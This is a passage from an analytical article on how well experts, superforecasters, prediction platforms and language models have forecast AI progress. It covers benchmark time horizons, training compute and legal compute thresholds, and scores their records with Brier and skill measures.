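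On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimated time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November, the horizon would have passed the other two medians by the end of May.

The panel's longer forecasts imply an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from the 2026 median of 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the horizon would double about once every three years after 2026. Even the slow trend of 2019–2025 was several times faster. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

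Forecasters can also overestimate fast growth. In the discussion thread on *AI 2027*, another commenter read the scenario's steepest curve as implying an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the 80% horizon was only 1.5 hours.

In an earlier LEAP survey, conducted in November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast.

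A reader's comment on that article shows why the miss is less dramatic than it looks. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and each of the previous leaders had solved one. With so few problems, a record can jump by chance. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 39%. In practice the chance is lower because the models face the same problems, but the best score still tends to come from a model that got lucky. Forecasters who consider only what a typical leading model can do will therefore tend to guess too low.

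LEAP's forecasts of AI's forecasting ability also seem to underestimate the pace of progress. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since reported that the best systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The forecast remains open because it requires AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score.

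The panel did worse on a question with no past scores to extrapolate from. Its experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or significantly help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030, according to Bazir in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64.

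### What makes a benchmark a poor target

Once top scores approach a benchmark's maximum, a stage benchmark makers call saturation, forecasts are usually accurate but rarely useful. If the best score is 95%, a forecast of a small rise can be wrong by only a few points, and the errors models still make reflect faulty tasks more than the limits of AI.

In February 2026, OpenAI judged that SWE-bench Verified scores no longer meant much, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a forecaster cannot correct for both without knowing the size of each effect. Companies also have less reason to report scores on a benchmark that a leading developer has dismissed, so a question about the best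 score at the end of 2026 could resolve on an old result even though models had improved.

Some benchmarks change between the forecast and its resolution. OSWorld's developers altered most of its tasks in July 2025 and about 10% of the instructions after that, and another 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. The starting score of 24.5% and the result of 72.6% therefore came from partly different tests. Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3%, which would have halved the median forecast's error.

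Replacing a saturated benchmark is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if METR added 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours, having two experts attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The cost grows with the length of the tasks, which is one reason METR often estimates how long tasks take people instead of measuring it.

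METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the update's title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can yet fit a curve to scores on these tasks because there are no earlier scores.

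Existing trends may not carry over to such work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them. METR's measure also depends on tasks that take people longer being harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that this pattern did not hold on the varied projects of the Remote Labor Index.

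Even a correct benchmark forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what AI will do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with OpenAI and Google data on tasks inside those companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so the figures measure different things, and Naam is an outspoken critic of the faster forecasts. Still, these gaps are much larger than any of the forecasting errors on METR's own measure.

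## Forecasts of computing power

Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated AI models' progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, according to Javier Prieto's analysis for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. These errors went in opposite directions even though models score higher on benchmarks partly because developers train them with more computing power each year. Forecasters also overestimated the number of research papers. They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions about AI progress had clear answers by June 2023.

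### The Metaculus tournament

Prieto checked for bias by noting the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes fall at every percentile equally often, and the 69 outcomes together were consistent with that. The bias appeared only when he separated the categories, because the errors on benchmarks and on computing power had offset each other. Forecasts that were too high were often much too high. Outcomes were more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, although with good calibration they would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th.

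Prieto measured accuracy with a log score that compares each forecast with a uniform one, which spreads the probability evenly over the question's range:

log score = log₂(f(y) ÷ u)

Here f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome y, and u is the density of the uniform forecast. A higher score is better, unlike with the Brier score. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on Metaculus. This means that the tournament's forecasts typically gave the outcome about 1.6 times as much probability as a uniform guess, and those on the whole site 4.5 times as much.

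Part of that gap may have little to do with AI. Doubling the width of a question's range halves u and adds 1 to the score of the same forecast, so the entire gap could be explained if the ranges on the site's other questions were just 2.8 times as wide as those on the AI questions. Many of the AI questions also closed more than a year before their outcomes were known, which is unusual on Metaculus. Prieto found no sign that a longer wait reduced accuracy, but his 95% interval for the effect was ±0.002 per unit of time. If the unit was a day, a year's wait could have lowered the score by up to 0.73, which is more than the average score.

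About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform guess. That is not necessarily a poor result, because even a perfect forecaster can do worse. Someone who knows that two dice are fair gives each sum from 5 to 9 a probability above the uniform 1 in 11, and each of the other six sums a probability below it. She beats the uniform guess only when the sum is from 5 to 9, which happens two-thirds of the time.

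Prieto mainly doubted whether the computing questions were relevant to AI. Some were about the total power of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Those machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top ones don't have GPUs, the chips developers use to train most AI models. Other questions were about how much computing power a dollar buys. The biggest misses on those came from a temporary jump in GPU prices, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Prieto also suspected that the number of papers published in six months depends more on conference dates than on growth in research.

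None of this is good evidence about forecasts of training compute. Training compute kept growing very fast, so a forecaster who lowered her forecasts of it because of the tournament would have made them worse.

### The trend and a two-year extrapolation

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, in a copy from September 2026, gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute).

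Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the largest run starts at C and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches C × gᵗ after t years:

| Growth per year | July 2026 | July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 times | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 12.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 times | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 18 × 10²⁷ |

The highest forecast for July 2027 is 2.25 times the lowest, but this range covers only the uncertainty about the growth rate, not how far a single run may be from the trend. In September 2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, which used a fifth of the computing power in the central forecast for July 2026. Developers may have completed larger runs without disclosing them. Starting the forecast from a record run also tends to make it too high, because record runs are usually above the trend.

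Growth in training compute may slow. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, or 13 times over two years instead of 25.

Chip production also limits growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, and longer runs add a factor of 1.4. For the largest run to grow 5 times a year, the remaining factor of about 1.4 (5 ÷ (2.5 × 1.4)) has to come from using a bigger share of the new chips every year, which can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's total because they started with a small share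 of it. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

### Earlier forecasts of the largest run

Forecasters have usually predicted the cost of the largest training run rather than its FLOP. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) predicted cost, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their forecasts with those in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra's report estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train an AI that transforms the economy.

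| Forecast | Value | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020: costliest run by 2025 | $1 billion | About $500 million (Grok 4) |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022: costliest run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | Exceeded by 2023 |
| GPT-5, if OpenAI had kept to its own trend | 10²⁷ FLOP | Less than GPT-4.5 |
| Josh You of Epoch AI, 2025: next pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Not before 2027 | None known by September 2026 |

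The superforecasters' median was too low even though they made it two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. Training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, Grok 4's $500 million is equivalent to roughly $270 million at the end of 2024, almost eight times their forecast. Many participants estimated the current cost and then applied a modest multiplier, which works poorly for a quantity that more than triples every year. They also expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050.

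Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. However, she expected that the most expensive training run would be for an unreleased model and would cost two to eight times as much as the most expensive run for a released one. If she was right, her forecast may have been accurate or too low, but nobody outside the companies could check.

A good forecast of computing power can still lead to a bad forecast of what AI will be able to do. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, finds that she came fairly close on spending and on the price of computing power. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, but later estimates put them at about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold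 and 243-fold. She had based her figure mainly on one study of image classifiers and had said that she spent the least time on this part.

### Why one year's largest run is hard to forecast

The size of each year's largest training run depends on one company's decision. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's database of notable models to calculate the share of each year's total training compute that went into the largest model. The share was 46% in 2020, the year of GPT-3, 15% in 2022 and about 10% in 2024. Their own forecasts allowed for a share between 5% and 50%. A forecaster who knew next year's total training compute exactly could therefore still overestimate or underestimate the largest run several-fold.

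Compute spending has also been growing at different rates across companies, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At those rates, spending would grow about 16-fold and 9-fold over two years, so a forecast of the largest training run depends partly on which company carries it out.

A larger compute budget doesn't necessarily lead to a larger final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models accounted for about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If OpenAI had raised its share to MiniMax's, it could have more than doubled its spending on final runs without buying more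 chips.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a company choosing to leave the trend. Developers first pretrain a language model on huge amounts of text, then improve it in post-training. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to improve models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not have time to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller model to make GPT-5.

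OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Someone who had correctly forecast that increase would probably still have been wrong about whether training compute rose or fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Developers also need chips for inference (answering users' requests). In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. He says that using about half its chips for three months on one run "would be pretty irresponsible". The same article gives an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. You based his forecast that no such pretraining run would come before 2027 on these constraints rather than on the trend, and it has held up better so far.

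Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. It reasoned that post-training would soon use as much compute as pretraining, and that further gains would then again require larger runs. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has since come out, but checking the prediction requires estimates of both models' training compute.

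### Outcomes that are themselves estimates

Companies seldom disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI published a list, complete to about mid-2025, of 33 models that it believed had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It labelled nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. The figure came directly from the developer's announcement for only one model, Inflection-2.

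Epoch AI can calculate a model's training compute if the company reports the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits an S-curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0 for the error. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 2.2 is about six months of growth and a factor of 5 is a full year.

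Such an error can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold, but the benchmark method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵. The method also makes it circular to predict benchmark scores from compute, because some of the compute figures come from benchmark scores.

Estimates of the same training run can differ by even more. Transformer reported suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's statements about GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. It lists the model at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of its figure for Grok 4, but later wrote that GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4.

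Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model's training compute could include or exclude the large model's. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) asks about the largest AI "experiment", while a related Metaculus question asks for the "highest estimated computation". The second wording is easier to resolve because it requires only a published estimate, but participants are then partly forecasting what the estimator will publish.

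### How many models will pass the legal thresholds

The AI Act's stricter duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and the US diffusion rule on chip exports used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasting how many models will exceed such a threshold is one way to forecast how widely a law will apply.

Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the first given three times the weight of the second. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models using a pattern in data from 2017 to 2023, in which models of one size class together received about ten times as much compute as models a tenth of their size. They ran the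 calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Training compute above | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

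Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers a month later with a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models, then sampled models up to that size from the historical distribution of training compute. It forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

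Kumar and Manning checked their model against 2020–2023, and every count fell within its 90% interval. But they had fitted the model to data that included those years, so the check doesn't show how well it predicts later ones. There seems to be no complete public count for late 2026 to test it against. The best available check is the mid-2025 list, which has 33 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost exactly halfway between the forecast medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The forecast looks somewhat high at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the halfway point would have been three or four AI models. The list has only two with estimates above that level, and one of those estimates is speculative.

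The only figure from 2026 is the number of models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. As of September, no known model had passed that level, and Grok 4 was still the largest known training run. The count of zero is below the median forecast of two for the end of the year but inside the interval.

Poor measurement limits how well anyone can score these forecasts. Epoch AI named 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ FLOP but that might be above it. The mid-2025 count would rise to 55 if all 22 were above the threshold, or fall to 23 if none were and the ten speculative entries already in the count were also below it. That range is about as wide as Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2025, so even a forecast that matched the true number could look wrong.

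The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number that a law covers. Three of the 33 models generate video and may not count as general-purpose, and four are Chinese models that the Act would not cover unless their developers offered them in the EU. Excluding these seven leaves 26. But companies that substantially modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own, and neither forecast counts modified versions separately.

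A regulator could avoid a growing caseload by defining the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of that run, with hardly any change from 2025 to 2028. But the forecast is very uncertain. The 90% interval for 2026 is 6 to 29, so its upper end is almost five times its lower end, compared with 2.3 times for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. One reason for the difference is that the count above 10²⁵ FLOP is cumulative and includes models that already exist. Another is that a relative threshold moves with the largest run, which is the hardest part to predict.

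The EU can also change the fixed threshold. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the median forecast for the end of 2028 would fall from 165 models to 81. Forecasting how many models the Act will cover by then therefore requires predicting whether the EU will change the threshold, as well as how computing power will grow.

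## Platforms and reports that asked both kinds of question

Different groups of people usually forecast laws and benchmark scores, so a gap in accuracy may reflect the forecasters more than the subject. Metaculus, the State of AI Report, AI Digest and the LEAP panel have each used a single group of forecasters for both kinds of question, or for close equivalents.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

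In 2023 Metaculus analysed all its resolved questions about AI and scored two forecasts for each. The first, the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts. The second, the Metaculus Prediction, comes from an algorithm that gives more weight to users with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme. The skill scores below are calculated from the published averages.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Skill | CRPS, 88 continuous questions | Skill |
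|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (50%, or an even spread) | 0.250 | 0% | 0.172 | 0% |
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 17% | 0.096 | 44% |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 27% | 0.103 | 40% |

The community's skill was more than twice as high on continuous questions. The columns separate questions by format rather than subject, so this difference doesn't show that metrics are easier to forecast than policy events. Most policy questions are binary and most metric questions are continuous, but a question about whether a model would pass a given score belongs in the binary column, and one about the date of a new law belongs in the continuous column. Metaculus's AI categories covered laws, export bans, company strategies, funding for AI labs, the popularity of research fields, AI capabilities and hardware. The continuous questions probably lean towards metrics, because the analysis included the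 AI progress tournament, but there is no similar reason to think that the 64 binary questions were mainly about policy.

The two baselines also differ in how hard they are to beat. If a forecaster knew only which half of the range each outcome would fall in, and spread her probability evenly over that half, her expected CRPS would be about 0.083. An even spread over the whole range would score about 0.167, so her skill would be 50%, more than the community achieved. For a quantity that rarely falls, such as a benchmark record, she may be able to work out the correct half from the current value alone.

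Always forecasting 50% is a weak baseline for binary questions if most of them resolve "no". In March 2023, Metaculus's public track record showed a community Brier score of 0.237 in its "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 across all subjects. About 36.5% of the binary questions in that category had resolved "yes", so a constant forecast of 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. That forecast requires hindsight, and Metaculus objected that the category contains only a small subset of its AI questions. But if the 64 questions had the same share of "yes" answers, the community's skill on them would be 11% relative to that constant forecast, instead of 17% relative to 50%.

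Metaculus also argued that a score of 0.207 does not mean the forecasts were poor. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score worse than that on any event with a true probability between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the community's average probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. With only 64 questions, luck could account for part of the gap.

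The gap in skill also depends on how forecasts are combined. It is 27 percentage points with the Community Prediction and 13 with the Metaculus Prediction, for the same questions and users. Making forecasts more extreme seems to have helped on the binary questions. On some continuous questions, according to a comment by one of the analysis's authors, the community was already overconfident and the adjustment made that worse.

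The binary and continuous questions may also have had different forecast horizons, which would affect their skill scores. In the "artificial intelligence" category, the community's Brier score was 0.205 a month before resolution and 0.254 a year before, though only 13 questions had been open that long.

### The State of AI Report's scorecard

Since 2018 the State of AI Report has graded 69 of its yearly predictions as hits, partial hits or misses and labelled each by subject. Its "Policy" and "Research" labels are the closest to policy events and technical metrics.

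| Label | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Share of hits | Share with half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 43% | 64% |
| Research | 10 | 3 | 5 | 56% | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 2 | 2 | 3 | 29% | 43% |
| All 69 predictions | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Policy and research score the same when partial hits get half credit, but research would be 13 points ahead if only full hits counted. The tie is therefore very weak evidence about how predictable they are. The policy sample is also tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for its share of full hits is 10% to 82%, which contains the whole interval for research, 31% to 78%.

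The labels don't separate the subjects cleanly. One of the three correct policy predictions was that AI companies would change how they collect data, which is not a decision by a public body. The prediction that a government would block the sale of a machine-learning company is labelled "Geopolitics". Many of the research predictions are about breakthroughs or accepted papers and don't involve a measured quantity.

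Across all the labels, about six predictions named a specific action by a government, regulator or international body. The prediction that US or British competition authorities would investigate the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI was correct, and the prediction of the blocked sale was wrong. Four were partly correct: Trump's order against state AI laws, an investigation into the misuse of generative AI in the 2024 US election, a national security review of a foreign state's investment in an AI lab, and an emergency debate at NATO or the UN after an AI-driven attack. Counting each partly correct prediction as half, the success rate was 50%.

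Four of the six predictions were partial hits, which is a high share. Two of those four, on Trump's order and the emergency debate, had more than one condition. For example, the UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September 2026, but not in response to an attack.

Lenient grading affects the research results too. In 2021 the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% on ImageNet, a standard test, with a tenth of the record holder's parameters. It counted Google's MaxViT as a hit, although the model missed both targets, scoring 89.53% with about a fifth of the record holder's parameters. The report also gave half credit to the policy prediction about the election investigation, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." Regrading both as misses would lower the research score to 58% and the policy score to 57%. There are so few policy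 predictions that changing one from a hit to a miss lowers the policy score by 14 points.

The report does not give probabilities either, so readers cannot calculate a Brier score or tell bold predictions from safe ones. One of the policy hits was that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, which most observers would have thought likely. The prediction that an open model would overtake OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks was riskier, but each counts as one hit, so a publication can raise its hit rate on either subject by choosing safer predictions.

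### AI Digest's questions on risk, revenue and public concern

AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked for probabilities. Its median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close, but the same participants did less well on OpenAI's risk classifications, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology, according to Epoch AI.

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for dealing with dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rated its models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. Participants estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

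| Risk area | Increase | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Voided | – |

The three valid forecasts have an average score of 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by saying 50% each time. They are too few, and too closely linked to the general progress of OpenAI's models, to show whether the participants had any skill.

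No public body decides how a company rates its own model, so the rating is not a policy event, but forecasting it raises similar difficulties. The forecaster has to predict both what the model can do and how the company will apply its rules. The company can also change those rules, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it removed persuasion from its framework, which left the question about persuasion without an answer.

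The written explanations suggest why the median was too low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model could reach the high rating either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving enough help to someone with only basic training. Many participants argued that models would not be able to enable truly novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Some participants also thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk, much as others had expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench.

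Revenue was the largest underestimate in dollar terms. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Participants started from a baseline of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date because its OpenAI component came from August 2024. Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from that higher baseline, but it grew almost fivefold.

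However, the revenue forecast looks much better against a baseline of no change, because the participants correctly expected fast growth, though they underestimated how fast. Revenue grows multiplicatively, so it makes sense to measure errors as ratios. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast but 4.75 times the $6.4 billion starting point. Comparing the logarithms of these ratios gives a skill of 59% relative to the baseline, not far below the two-thirds that the same participants achieved on the benchmarks.

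Forecasters did far worse than a "no change" baseline when predicting what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure was about 0.45% in 2024, the median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. The median forecast's error was roughly eight times the baseline's. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to cause a surge in public attention.

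Epoch AI attributes the weaker results outside benchmarks partly to a lack of good data to extrapolate from. That fits the forecasts of risk ratings, which had changed only a few times. It does not explain the forecast of public concern, because participants had a recent polling figure and would have done much better by repeating it. They seem to have assumed that the public would react to AI as strongly as they did.

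### LEAP's question on restricting a model release

The LEAP panel, whose experts underestimated METR's time horizon in April 2026, forecast a policy event a few weeks later, estimating when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance of such a restriction by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

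These numbers imply a nearly constant annual risk. If no government has acted by 2028, the chance that one acts in the next two years is 25 ÷ 75, or a third, which is about 18% a year. For 2030 to 2034, the same calculation gives about 16% a year. No year therefore stands out as the likely turning point in the median expert's forecast. Some panellists did expect an early restriction, and they cited as triggers the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2026, and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Others argued that such voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release.

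On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive did not count, because LEAP's question covered restrictions on a model's initial release and Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who had correctly expected the government to cut off access to a leading model that summer would still have been wrong on the question.

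The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon can't yet be compared with its forecast of government action. The first evidence on the time horizon came before the April survey closed, while the question about restricting a release could stay open until 2030 or later. Results on metrics often arrive within months, so forecasters get many more chances to learn from their errors on metrics than on policy questions.

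### AI forecasters by topic

AI systems could provide the larger samples that these human records lack, because they can answer hundreds of questions at little cost. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve language models on 464 binary Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, all about events after the models' training data ended. Each model received summaries of news articles and made five forecasts per question, which Lu combined. The outcome came an average of 38 days after the forecast.

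The table shows the average Brier scores of OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model on the main set of 334 questions, with the number of questions in brackets. For the smaller set, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, so that it could not include later information.

| Question set | Politics | Economics and finance | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 0.120 (112) | 0.135 (82) | 0.149 (45) |
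| From October 2024 | 0.087 (46) | 0.155 (34) | 0.166 (18) |

All twelve models scored better on politics than on science and technology in the first set, and eleven did in the second. This is the opposite of what one would expect if policy were harder to forecast than metrics. But the models answered the same questions and read the same news, so their results are not independent. For o3 in the first set, the gap between the two topics is 0.029. If its scores vary as much within each topic as they do overall, the standard error of that gap is about 0.031, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

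The topics also differ from policy events and technical metrics. Some political questions were about measured numbers, such as whether Donald Trump's or Kamala Harris's net favourability in the polls would be above −8 on a certain day. Economics questions were often about whether a figure such as inflation would fall in a given range. Lu suggests that language models handle numbers poorly, or that economic figures are mostly random over a few weeks. The political questions may also have been easier. Lu gives no base rates by topic, so we cannot calculate skill from the scores.

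There were also fewer independent questions than the totals imply. In a tournament for AI forecasters in the same quarter, Metaculus split numerical questions into several binary ones, such as whether US economic growth would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* proposes a weight for each question in a group of N related ones:

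weight = log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

Three questions about different thresholds for the same number each get a weight of 0.5, so together they count as 1.5 questions. About 60% of the tournament's questions had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest had a weight of 1. By that standard, 300 questions contain about as much information as 210 independent ones.

The subjects rank in the same order for Lu's human experts as for the models. Metaculus paid ten forecasters with strong records to answer 157 of the questions. Their median Brier score was 0.017 on politics, 0.031 on economics and 0.163 on science and technology, but the last figure rests on only 12 questions. Lu concludes that the experts were far ahead by comparing their medians with the models' averages. That comparison is unsound because a few very poor forecasts can raise an average a lot without changing the median. Over all their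 questions, the experts' median score was 0.0225, but their average was 0.157, which is worse than o3's average of 0.135 on the full set.

A later Metaculus tournament, for the first months of 2026, included questions with numerical answers. Metaculus (2026) compared the combined forecasts of ten AI systems with those of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In the table, a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

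| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Early 2026 | Questions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

In 2025 the AI systems were further behind the professionals on numerical questions than on yes-or-no questions, and in 2026 they were slightly ahead, but only on numerical questions. Metaculus warns against giving this breakdown much weight because the samples are small. The scores also don't show how predictable the answers were, because they only compare AI with the professionals, and the score is zero if both forecast a number equally badly.

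### ForecastBench's data-series and market questions

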